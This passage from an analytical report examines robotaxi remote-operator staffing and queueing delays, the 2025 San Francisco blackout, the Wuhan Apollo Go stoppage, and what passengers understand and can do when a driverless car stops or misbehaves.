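The advantage of a large pool depends on cars having unrelated problems. When requests arrive at the same moment, answering ten immediately takes ten operators and answering twenty takes twenty, so a larger pool needs just as many operators per request.

*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019) studies batches of help requests from driverless taxis, using data on New York taxis and disengagements of Cruise's test cars. Its calculations suggested large savings compared with having one operator for every car. For busy roads in Los Angeles and taxis in New York, the researchers also expressed staffing as the ratio of operators to the number of requests in a batch. To use this ratio, a company has to consider how many cars could get stuck at once, which an average request rate does not show.

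*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns* considers a much larger batch, in which 147,000 cars need a remote driver at once. Even if all 19,072 of Goodall's operators were on duty, each would have nearly eight cars to help. At five minutes per car, it would take almost 40 minutes to reach the last one.

### When a queue starts to grow

A simple formula gives a fleet's shortest possible average delay. N is the number of cars, c is the number of operators, and S is the time an operator spends on each request. Z is the average time a car drives between receiving an answer and sending its next request, and R is the average total delay. Transmission delay is small enough to ignore.

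Each car drives for Z and then waits for R, so the fleet sends N ÷ (Z + R) requests per second. The operators can answer at most c ÷ S per second. The first number cannot exceed the second for long, which means that R must be at least N × S ÷ c − Z. The delay also cannot be shorter than the time it takes to deal with the request. Together:

R ≥ max(S, N × S ÷ c − Z)

This is called a closed queue because a fixed number of cars goes through the cycle. A waiting car does not send another request, so the queue cannot grow forever.

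The table applies the formula to the invented fleet of 1,000 cars and 70 operators.

| Driving time between requests | Minimum average delay if each request takes 30 s | Minimum average delay if each request takes 15 s |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 30 s | 15 s |
| 10 minutes | 30 s | 15 s |
| 5 minutes | 129 s | 15 s |
| 2 minutes | 309 s | 94 s |
| 1 minute | 369 s | 154 s |

When each request takes 30 seconds, cars can request help every 10 minutes instead of every 20 without raising the minimum delay. Once the driving time between requests falls below about 6 minutes 40 seconds, each further minute cut from it adds a minute to the minimum delay. Real delays would start to rise slightly earlier because requests do not arrive evenly, but someone watching only the average delay would still get little warning.

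The formula also shows how a company could shorten a queue. When cars request help every two minutes, the company could bring the minimum delay back to 30 seconds by going from 70 operators to 200, or from 1,000 cars to 350. It could also change the software so that cars request help less often. Faster operators would help too, but they would have to spend only about nine seconds on each request to clear the queue, and even 15 seconds would be too slow.

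Faster answers are the most tempting of these remedies because they need no new staff, no new software and no cancelled trips. Halving the time per request has the same effect on the queue as doubling the number of operators, and new operators take far longer to arrange because they must be trained, which takes about 60 days in Motional's programme. Operators also have a strong reason to hurry, because once the queue has formed, every extra second they spend on each request adds N ÷ c seconds to the average delay, or about 14 seconds in this example. If they all took ten seconds longer to look at the scene, cars would wait over two minutes longer.

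A hurried operator has less time to notice what the car's request leaves out, and the resulting mistakes are harder to see than a queue. A manager can measure a queue immediately, but many wrong answers do no harm and may never be noticed. Hurrying may also save less time than the formula suggests, because an operator who misjudges a blocked lane may send the car somewhere it gets stuck again, which puts it back in the queue.

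### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post Waymo published three days later.

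Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that Waymo, citing trade secrets, declined to tell state regulators at a January meeting how many cars had stalled. Three weeks later, the company gave figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars had spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The city's transport agency replied on behalf of the fire, police and emergency management departments in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The timeline below combines the two filings with a text message that Mass Transit (2026) quoted.

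| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 pm | Waymo detects the first dark signals, and its cars cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 pm | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and operators take longer to respond |
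| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car that is blocking an ambulance |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a car that is blocking a fire crew on Grant Avenue |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about the same fire |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports to the city about driverless cars reach their peak |

Waymo's cars wait at dark signals until an operator handles their request, which helps explain why the queue grew. On an ordinary day, a car that works out how to proceed before an operator responds leaves the queue without taking any operator time. In the blackout, the cars sent more requests, and a larger share of them probably needed an operator.

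Waymo recorded 1,593 "stoppage events" in the affected area, nearly two for every car that went there. The regulator defines a stoppage event as a stop of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these events ended with the car continuing by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals in its summary of the city supervisors' hearing on 2 March 2026. The summary also appears to confuse stops with cars when it refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

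The number of stops is only a rough guide to how many cars were waiting for an operator. Waymo says the count includes delays from heavy traffic and other causes, so it may be too high. But it leaves out waits of less than two minutes. Most importantly, it does not show how long a typical stop lasted. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, and it keeps the detailed data in its regular reports to the state confidential.

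The city counted 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. SFMTA thinks this count is also incomplete, because staff put their normal duties ahead of record-keeping. It acknowledges that the effects of the stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

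### Were there simply too few operators?

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, because the company could not help so many cars at once. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the problems began.

Waymo describes a backlog, so a shortage of operators was part of the problem, but rough arithmetic suggests it may not have been the only cause. If all 829 cars had asked for help at the same moment and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 operators could have replied to every car within about six minutes. Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a 30-second confirmation, each operator would have had about 50 minutes of work, spread over an afternoon and evening.

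Several things could explain the gap. Waymo may have had fewer than 70 operators in December, and they were also supporting cars in other cities. Only some of them may have had the right certification. Each answer could have taken much longer than 30 seconds in a dark, crowded junction, and a car that missed its chance to go might have had to ask again. Waymo has not published the figures that would show which of these mattered.

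The order in which operators took the requests may have mattered too. Soon after the blackout, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays escalate beyond what a lack of staff would cause. He labelled this as speculation, but he also noticed in pictures from the night that some robotaxis were blocking others. If the car at the front of a line is waiting for an answer, the car behind it can't move even if an operator helps it. A system that treats each car separately could not identify which one to release first.

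Stalled cars can also lead to more requests. They slow the traffic around them, and other cars may then need help with blocked lanes and crowded junctions. Z therefore falls as R rises, but the formula treats Z as fixed, so it would underestimate the delay in these conditions.

If a car pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not, instead of reaching a minimal risk condition, Smith thinks Level 3 would arguably be a more accurate classification than Level 4. The 7,000 successful crossings do not resolve this objection, because it concerns the cars that stayed where they were. The objection also weakens the companies' assurance that safety does not depend on a prompt reply, since a stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still block an ambulance.

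### First responders on hold

Police, firefighters and dispatchers who need a Waymo car moved can call a dedicated hotline. On the night of the blackout, callers to this hotline also had to wait. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the phone. The average call lasted five minutes, but one lasted 53. According to the city's filing, most of that call was spent on hold, while KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that all of it was.

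The dispatchers were already busy, with about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. A dispatcher on hold with Waymo has less time for other emergencies, so a staff shortage at the company makes the city's own shortage worse.

An ambulance left for its call at 5:14 pm and stopped behind a disabled Waymo car. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when Waymo's field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. A dispatcher trying to get a car moved away from a fire on Grant Avenue was still on hold at 5:53, 21 minutes after the city first told driverless car companies to avoid the area. Stalled cars also blocked public transport vehicles in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

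These delays to emergency and transport services do not measure how long a car waited for remote advice. The ambulance crew needed someone to come and move the car. A company could answer every software request within seconds and still leave a road blocked for half an hour if it had too few people answering phones or too few field crews nearby.

When nobody from the company arrives, first responders may have to move the car themselves. Waymo knew of two cases during the blackout, while the city documented at least four. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency management department, told the March hearing that her colleagues were becoming "a default roadside assistance" service, according to The Voice of San Francisco. According to Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, a Waymo spokesperson replied that first responders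 had asked for the ability to move its cars, and that the company did not want this to become the default.

Both statements can be true. Firefighters would rather be able to move a car than not, and they would also rather not need to.

The hotline had also failed before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, while the city was running its emergency operations centre, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls "without effective response from Waymo", according to SFMTA. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

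### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main technical response was to make its cars request help less often. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives cars there more information, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic signals. This should be more effective than asking operators to hurry, because it leaves them fewer requests to answer.

Removing the checks means that cars cross more junctions without human confirmation when the traffic lights are out. Waymo says it introduced the checks out of caution in its early deployment and that its cars recognise inactive signals confidently in most situations. The important missing figure is how often operators told a car not to go. If they almost never did, the checks mostly caused delay, but if they did so regularly, removing them carries a risk.

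Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that it can act sooner. By its account, requests surged at about 5 pm that evening, but it did not suspend the service until 5:55. Its staff told the hearing that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic, and that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The delay was therefore partly meant to serve passengers, although it left more cars on the road as the queue of requests grew.

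Suspending rides does not clear a queue immediately. Cars already stuck still need help, and those returning to a depot may have to cross more dark junctions on the way. Zoox told Markey in a letter that it monitors how busy its operators are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more operators or move work to another centre. These measures would disrupt service less than a full suspension if Zoox acted before a queue formed, but the letter includes no threshold for acting and no example of the policy in use.

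According to SFCTA, Waymo has increased training for hotline staff who handle emergency calls and introduced a system for deciding which problems to handle first. At the hearing, company representatives would not say how many cars each operator supports or when Waymo would increase its capacity. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed more staff and a way to add workers quickly in emergencies.

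The California Public Utilities Commission later asked Waymo for more information about its procedures during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident response teams, the steps it takes to limit disruption and how it communicates with riders. The commission approved Waymo's expansion into more of California on 14 August 2026 (*Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's public transport agency had objected, citing the San Francisco blackout, but the commission's staff ruled that its concerns were outside the scope of their review.

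The changes to the software deal mainly with dark traffic signals. An earthquake, the example Koopman gave, could also leave debris on the roads, damage bridges and disrupt mobile networks. Cars would then request help for many different reasons, and marking an area as blacked out would resolve few of those requests.

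## What do passengers understand about what the car is doing?

A passenger whose car is waiting for human help can look out of the window, check the cabin screen or the company's app, and try to call support staff. These staff may not be the remote operators who help the car, so a passenger can be talking to the company while the car is still waiting for an operator.

### What the screen shows

Waymo's passenger screen shows the car's planned route and a simplified map of the street, with the vehicles, people and other objects that the automated driving system (ADS) has detected. In a presentation, Waymo describes the screen as showing "what the Waymo Driver sees", where "Waymo Driver" is the company's name for its ADS.

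This shows passengers some of what the software has detected and the car's planned path, but less about how the software interprets the scene. The Waymo car that stopped for the school bus in Austin was empty, but a passenger might have seen the bus in the right place on the map without knowing that the software had low confidence in its reading of the bus's signals.

The map also shows only the software's interpretation of the road. If the ADS fails to recognise that cones have closed a lane, the lane may appear open on the screen. A passenger who compares the map with the view outside could notice the mistake, but only if they know the map is not a camera picture.

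### What Waymo tells riders about stops

In a May 2024 version of its help pages, Waymo warns riders that the car may pull over, or stop in the road if necessary, when the automated driving system determines that this is safest. Waymo asks riders to stay in the car with their seat belts on and contact support staff, who will explain the next steps and send a roadside crew if needed.

On another page from the same month, Waymo says the car sometimes "just needs a moment to decide how to proceed" and may start again on its own. If it can't continue, Waymo promises that a crew will arrive within a few minutes and drive the passenger to their destination. The screen shows details of the crew member, who wears a yellow vest.

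According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, support staff contact passengers after a collision through the car's speakers or by phone, and Waymo sends a roadside crew and contacts the emergency services. In other situations, passengers can contact support at any hour by pressing a button on the screen or calling through the app. If neither works, Waymo's *Contact Support* advises them to keep their phone handy so that the company can call them, which depends on someone at Waymo having noticed the problem.

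These pages give passengers reasonable instructions, but passengers cannot tell from general advice which kind of stop they are in. "A moment to decide" could describe a car working out a path by itself, a car waiting for a remote operator's answer, or the first few seconds of a stop that will last an hour.

### How long will the wait be?

The time a car has already been stopped says a lot about how much longer it will stay there, but only to someone who knows how long stops usually last. Suppose that 99% of stops are short, with an average of 10 seconds, and 1% are long, with an average of 30 minutes. Suppose also that a stop of either kind is equally likely to end at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If the car is still stationary after t seconds:

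Chance of a long stop = 0.01e^(−t/1800) ÷ (0.01e^(−t/1800) + 0.99e^(−t/10))

| Time already stopped | Chance that this is a long stop | Average further wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1% | 28 s |
| 30 s | 17% | 5 minutes |
| 60 s | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 2 minutes | Over 99% | 30 minutes |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the expected remaining wait can grow as the passenger waits. The message "we'll be moving shortly" would be accurate at first and badly wrong a minute later. The company can calculate the real figures from its records, but a passenger on a second or third trip has almost no experience from which to estimate them.

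A long wait doesn't necessarily mean the trip is over. Nearly all the long stops Waymo reported during the San Francisco blackout ended with the car continuing by itself. A passenger who got out after three minutes may have left a car that was about to move, while others might have kept waiting for one that wasn't going to.

A car can also keep driving when the trip is not going as planned. ABC7 News' *Waymo detour leaves SF tourist temporarily stuck inside garage with other robotaxis* (2025) reports that in July 2025, a passenger on his way to a conference in San Francisco found that his Waymo had turned off the street into a parking garage full of other Waymos, with no staff in sight.

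### Guessing from the window

When passengers don't know what the car is doing, they guess from what they can see. One rider who got stuck in the blackout, an artificial intelligence engineer, told Fortune that many people were crossing the street because the traffic lights were out, so he believed "the Waymo just didn't know what to do". He stayed for a couple of minutes, tried to reach support for about three minutes, then gave up and got out.

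His guess was sensible and may have been right. But Waymo's operators also had a backlog of requests from its cars that evening. He couldn't have known that from looking at the street, even though he knew more about AI than most passengers do. If his car was waiting for an operator, it could have stayed put after the crossing cleared.

Other guesses are further from the truth. Fortune reported in January 2025 that when a Waymo kept circling a parking lot, its passenger first thought a friend was playing a prank on him. He had taken only one short Waymo ride before. People understand strange behaviour by comparing it with what they know, and new riders have little experience of how robotaxis fail.

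### Understanding, trust and comfort

A passenger can feel calm or frightened whether or not they understand what the car is doing. To measure understanding, a researcher could ask passengers during a stop why the car has stopped, who is dealing with it and what will happen next, and then compare their answers with the car's records. Asking whether they felt safe measures comfort, and asking whether they would ride again measures something closer to trust.

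The study setting also matters. Simulators let researchers repeat the same stop, but participants face no real danger. Staged rides use a real vehicle, sometimes with a hidden driver, and feel more realistic, but researchers still arrange the stop and decide when it ends. Only a real service has passengers with appointments to keep and no researcher to help them.

The gaze and heartbeat measurements in the ETRI simulator experiment can reveal tension, but not whether a passenger knew that the connection was poor.

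In *Why did my car just do that?* (2015), Jeamin Koo and colleagues tested how a car's explanations affected 64 people in a driving simulator. The car could brake automatically, and the researchers varied whether it announced what it was doing ("the car is braking"), why ("obstacle ahead"), both or neither. Participants preferred hearing only the reason. They drove worst when they heard only the action and most safely when they heard both, but hearing both made them feel worse.

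These participants were drivers who could use the information to steer or brake. Robotaxi passengers can't, so the information wouldn't help them drive, but it might still make them uncomfortable. The experiment also measured driving and attitudes, which are only indirect evidence of understanding. Its results are still a good reason not to judge an explanation by how pleasant people find it.

The incidents below happened on real services, and passengers described what they thought at the time in interviews and social media posts. People who had a frightening ride are more likely to talk to reporters than people who waited quietly for a minute, so these accounts show how misunderstandings can arise but not how common they are.

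### The construction-zone ride of May 2026

Elliot Slade and his fiancée took a Waymo from San Mateo towards their home in San Francisco. On the freeway, the car drove through cones into a construction zone, with police behind it. Slade described the ride soon afterwards in posts on X, which the motoring site Guessing Headlights quoted. He also spoke to CBS News (*San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*) and, in June, to Johns (2026, *Trapped in a haywire Waymo*).

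| Moment | What the couple saw or heard | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Before the closed lanes | A voice telling them to keep their seat belts on | "A remote operator or something" had joined them |
| At the merge | Lanes disappearing and the car trying to move over | The car would pull over and they would be safe |
| In the construction zone, for about 20 seconds | Cones, signs, trucks, sirens and rising speed | The car had "freaked out" and they were going to die |
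| After leaving the freeway | A quiet residential street and a Waymo representative on the line | They wanted to get out |

The passengers reasonably expected the car to pull over, since a robotaxi in difficulty is supposed to do that and Waymo tells riders to expect it. That expectation made the acceleration more frightening. They had noticed the cones and the merging traffic, but what they knew about the service led them to predict the car's behavior wrongly.

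Their conclusion that the car had "freaked out" suggests a kind of panic. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo later gave a different explanation for a group of similar incidents, in which seven of its cars drove between cones into active freeway construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. The company said the ADS had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report doesn't identify Slade's ride, but it was probably one of the seven, because his posts are dated 19 May and describe the ride as having happened that night.

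If so, the ADS may not have detected an emergency. A screen that accurately showed what the system detected could have displayed an ordinary open lane while the passengers watched construction trucks go by and recognized the danger.

Slade also wrote that the car "sped away from the cops". A car that accelerates with sirens behind it looks to a passenger as though it is fleeing, but the public record doesn't show whether the ADS had recognised the police. Waymo's fix included a better response to emergency vehicles when the car may be in a construction zone, which suggests that this response needed improvement.

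It is unclear when the couple first heard from a person. On X, Slade wrote that the voice came on just before the car "started freaking out", but CBS News reports that they finally heard from a representative after the car had pulled over. Both could be true if the first voice was a recording, or an employee who did not stay on the line. Slade couldn't tell, calling it "a remote operator or something", so he did not know whether anyone was watching or able to intervene.

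Slade says "no one was picking up" during the drive through the construction zone. At the 70 mph he remembers, a car covers about 600 metres in 20 seconds, and an agent would have had to answer, look at the scene and explain it in that time. Phone support is poorly suited to an emergency this brief, even when it is well staffed.

After the car stopped, the representative said the experience had looked stressful and asked whether they wanted to continue the journey. They said no, and Slade took an Uber home. He does not mention being told why the car had entered the zone or whether it might do so again.

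They needed that information to answer the agent's question, but she may not have had it. Waymo's safety committee met on 19 May and restricted freeway driving until the company had found the causes, so support staff probably couldn't have explained the car's behaviour on the night. The agent could still have said that the cause was unknown. By offering to continue, she may have implied that the car was fit to drive.

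Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The remedy helps cars recognise freeway construction zones and slow down in them, and allows more remote assistance if a car enters one. In describing the remedy, Waymo mentioned no change to what passengers see or hear. The company resumed freeway trips on 25 June, but California later barred its driverless cars from freeways after further incidents, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

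Slade told CBS News that he would find it hard to trust autonomous vehicles until he saw an independent study and transparent data. By June he had taken one more Waymo ride, which felt "kind of freaky". People's behavior can differ from what they say about trust, so studies should measure both.

### The gridlock of 4 July 2026

Waymo's cars got stuck again after the Independence Day fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, but counts of how many differ. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* gives around a dozen, while The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) gives dozens. KQED reports that more than 30 blocked the show's only parking area for hours. Some of these figures may cover different places or different times that evening.

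At first the cars were stuck in traffic, like everyone else. Then some ran out of battery power, and Waymo's roadside crew or a tow truck had to remove them. From inside, the second hour could have looked the same as the first, even though at some point the car had become unable to finish the trip. A passenger who knew the battery was nearly empty could have realized this long before the traffic cleared.

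It is unclear how many people were in this position. Witnesses told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that some passengers got out, but SlashGear reports that it is unclear whether any did. The incident shows how a stop that begins as a delay can end the trip, but it gives little evidence of what passengers understood.

Waymo told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed to the congestion. That explains the first part of the delay and could have reassured a passenger, since other drivers were stuck too. But if the car was also running out of power, this explanation would have misled the passenger into expecting to move when the traffic did.

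People outside the cars also had little information, because they couldn't ask a driver what was wrong as they could with an ordinary taxi. One motorist who spent two hours in the traffic described people getting out and yelling at the Waymos because there was nobody at the wheel.

### The Wuhan stoppage

The clearest evidence of passengers receiving poor explanations comes from China. On 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm and suspected a system failure, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said at least 100 cars were affected, according to The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Police reported no injuries.

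One passenger's car stopped after turning a corner. The screen showed a message about a driving system malfunction and said that staff should arrive in five minutes, according to Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) gives a fuller version of the same account, which first appeared in Red Star News. The message also asked the passenger to stay in the car with the seat belt on. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed an SOS button. An agent answered within about 20 seconds, blamed a network fault, said that staff were on their way, offered a refund, and said the passenger could leave. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

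A passenger named Lu was stuck on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He said in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could have opened the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a video in which his calls to the number on the rear screen repeatedly ended automatically. For *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026), Insurance Journal interviewed a 26-year-old, possibly the same man, who needed more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes to reach support.

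The table compares the information that passengers received with what they experienced.

| Source | Information | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Staff expected in five minutes | Nobody had arrived after ten |
| SOS call | Staff on their way | The passenger left without seeing them |
| App | Lu's trip still active | His car stood still for a long time |
| Automated voice | A "network issue" | Lu heard this about 30 minutes after stopping |
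| Phone agents | A specialist on the way | The company cancelled the order with the rider still on an overpass |

The last row comes from a rider quoted by Information Age, who said that everyone who answered the phone claimed to have sent a specialist. The order was cancelled after 10:30 pm, as dump trucks drove past. The rider eventually got help, but called the agents' replies "useless platitudes". Cancelling the order may have corrected the company's records, but a rider still sitting in the car could easily have thought the company had given up on them.

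The first passenger received two explanations within minutes. The screen showed a driving system malfunction, and the agent described a network fault. Both could be true, because a lost connection could lead the driving system to stop the car. But a car with a network fault may recover when the connection returns, while one with faulty driving software may need a technician.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems had more likely failed than the driving software. If he was right, the app may have kept showing Lu's trip as active because it had received no newer information from the car. Lu said his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, which suggests it could still drive and may have been waiting for contact. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not published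 the cause, although some cars had returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August.

In Wuhan and in the San Francisco blackout, passengers found it hardest to reach support when they most needed an explanation. Support calls can all arrive at once, as can cars' requests to remote operators. Passengers can read a message on a screen without waiting for an agent, but someone still has to know the facts before writing it.

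### When does an explanation help?

An explanation improves understanding when it lets passengers predict what will happen next. A passenger who is told "Waiting for people to cross" can look outside to check whether it is true, and can expect the car to move when the crossing clears. With "Driving system malfunction", the passenger knows the cause but has to guess whether the car will recover. On a ring road with traffic on both sides, that message could be more alarming than none.

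Some explanations mainly encourage people to go along with a request. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, a researcher asked to go ahead of people who were about to use a photocopier. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed, and 93% agreed if the researcher added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. When the researcher had 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without the empty reason, and 42% agreed when given a real one.

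Passengers in a stopped car may behave like people asked to give up their place at a photocopier, though the situations differ. A vague message could be enough to keep someone seated for a minute on a quiet street, but it's unlikely to work for half an hour on an overpass, where following the instruction is riskier and the passenger needs a better reason.

A precise promise has a different weakness, because the passenger can tell when the company has broken it. The five-minute estimate in Wuhan probably kept the passenger calm at first, then made it harder to believe the next assurance that staff were coming. An estimate is still useful if the company updates it or admits it no longer knows when help will arrive. Hearing "we don't know why it did that" would have alarmed Slade and his fiancée, but it would have helped them decide whether to get back on the road in the same car.

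## What can a passenger without driving controls do?

A robotaxi passenger who is worried about the car can ask it to pull over, change the destination, call the company, call emergency services or get out. All of these are slower than pressing a brake pedal, and most depend on the automated driving system (ADS), a phone connection or staff.

Passengers without driving controls, like drivers, need time to understand a scene after something gets their attention. Someone who looks up from a phone when the car halts has to decide whether to stay, call for help or leave, and a wrong choice could put them in front of traffic. Takeover times from driving simulators do not apply to these passengers, because the ADS is responsible for bringing the car to a safe stop.

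Remote staff may know less about the scene than a driver in the car would. A taxi driver can hear shouting on the pavement or notice that a passenger looks ill, while some remote operators have no view of the cabin.

### Cars with and without a steering wheel

Waymo's cars have a steering wheel, but passengers may use only the screens and the seat and window controls, according to Waymo's *In-car features*. A reporter who tried the service wrote in PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* that the ride stops if anyone touches the wheel or tries to sit in the driver's seat. Passengers therefore can't drive out of trouble, and the wheel is useful mainly to Waymo's roadside crew, who can drive a stranded car away.

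Zoox's robotaxi and Tesla's Cybercab have no steering wheel, so a crew would need another way to move them. Funk and O'Neil (2026), in *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, report that federal regulators cleared Zoox on 30 July to deploy up to 2,500 of its vehicles over two years, and to charge for rides once it has state and local approval. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not supplied detailed evidence that the vehicles could operate safely.

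The buttons and doors matter more to passengers than the lack of a steering wheel. The table compares what companies tell riders, mainly in Waymo's help pages, Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) and Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026).

| | Waymo | Zoox | Tesla Cybercab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Yes, but off-limits | No | No |
| How to request a stop | App or cabin screen | Cabin screen or a call to staff | App, cabin screen or overhead Stop button |
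| What happens next | The car looks for a safe spot, and staff may call | Staff confirm the request, then the car pulls over when it is safe | The car pulls over when it is safe, and staff may call |
| How to open a door in an emergency | Pull the handle twice | Try the screen, then staff, then an emergency handle | Pull the door lever all the way up |
| Advice after an unexpected stop | Stay belted and contact staff | Stay belted and wait for the car or staff | Stay inside and contact staff |

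### Asking the car to stop or go elsewhere

When a passenger asks to pull over, the ADS chooses where and when to stop. In a Waymo, the in-car option is in the menu for cabin preferences, where a passenger in a hurry may not think to look. At Zoox, an employee first speaks to the riders to confirm what they want. This should prevent accidental stops, but the stop then depends on a working connection and an available employee, and both could be scarce during a citywide failure.

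Tesla warns that pulling over may take longer on a highway. The place the car chooses may also feel unsafe. In April 2026, a passenger in Dallas posted that a Tesla robotaxi had missed its exit, driven onto the highway and tried to pull over while traffic passed at 80 to 90 mph, by the passenger's estimate. The screen showed a message that the car was finding a safe location. A support agent came on the line, but the connection broke seconds later, according to the Miami Herald's *Tesla Robotaxi Tells Passenger to Exit Car at 40 MPH*.

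Changing the destination gives a passenger more influence over where the car goes, but only indirectly. Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that Waymo's support staff can change a stop or destination on request but cannot choose the car's route. A passenger who picks a new destination to avoid a street may still end up on it. A new destination also does not help a car that is stuck. InsideEVs' *A Tesla Robotaxi Kept Driving In Circles, Stumped By A Parking Lot* describes a rider on his 16th trip who had to call support because his car kept looping around a busy parking lot in Austin. A Tesla employee in the front seat did not intervene.

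### Calling for help

The emergency button above the seats in a Zoox calls the company, not 911, and Zoox says there may be a brief delay before the call connects. Zoox staff can then signal the car to pull over, contact first responders, or both. Zoox tells riders to dial 911 if someone's life is in danger, and Tesla tells riders in an emergency to call 911 before contacting its support staff.

A seriously ill passenger may need both a dispatcher to send an ambulance and a company employee to stop the car. Waymo's app handles this well. Its 911 button also sends an urgent alert to Waymo's support staff, according to Jalopnik's *Passengers Threatened And Harassed In Driverless Taxis Feel 'Powerless' To Protect Themselves*.

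Help can also be slow after it reaches the car. Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, wants all companies to use the same procedures for immobilising a car, opening its doors and contacting remote staff. He says a crew with a four-minute response time cannot look up each model on the way, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026).

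The right response to a collision depends on the company. A Tesla robotaxi should stop in its lane, turn on its hazard lights and start a call, and Tesla will call 911 if nobody answers. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises passengers to leave the car and move to a safe area if they can do so safely. A Waymo may keep driving after a crash until it reaches a safe place to stop, according to Waymo's *What to do after a collision*. A passenger used to Tesla's routine could therefore unfasten their seat belt before a Waymo has finished moving.

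### Getting out

All three companies generally ask passengers to stay inside after an unexpected stop. This is sensible when there is traffic outside or the car may start moving again, but bad advice if, for example, the cabin is filling with smoke.

Zoox's doors normally open on the kerb side, when the car has parked somewhere safe. Riders who need to get out elsewhere should first try the screen and then ask staff to open the doors. If staff tell them to leave immediately, or they cannot reach anyone, they can use one of two emergency handles. The handles are in diagonally opposite corners of the cabin, where a frightened passenger might not think to look.

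A light pull on the Cybercab's door lever opens the door at the end of a ride but doesn't stop the car during one. A full pull releases the door mechanically and, if the car is moving, makes the car end the trip and stop in its lane as soon as it safely can. At high speed, the car may pull over instead. The mechanical release also works without power, but a fully closed window may shatter, so Tesla tells riders to turn their heads away.

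Passengers may believe they are locked in when they are not. A woman whose group recorded its call to Waymo's support staff said the group got out only after threatening to broadcast live on social media. Waymo told The Daily Dot that its car had pulled over beside a 30 mph road with a sidewalk and that riders could have left at any time by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a passenger who pulls once and does not know about the second pull has good reason to think the door is locked.

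### Should passengers have an emergency stop?

An emergency stop would halt the car where it is, without first looking for a place to pull over. The Cybercab's lever does something close to this at lower speeds. The car's overhead Stop button only requests a pull-over and calls support.

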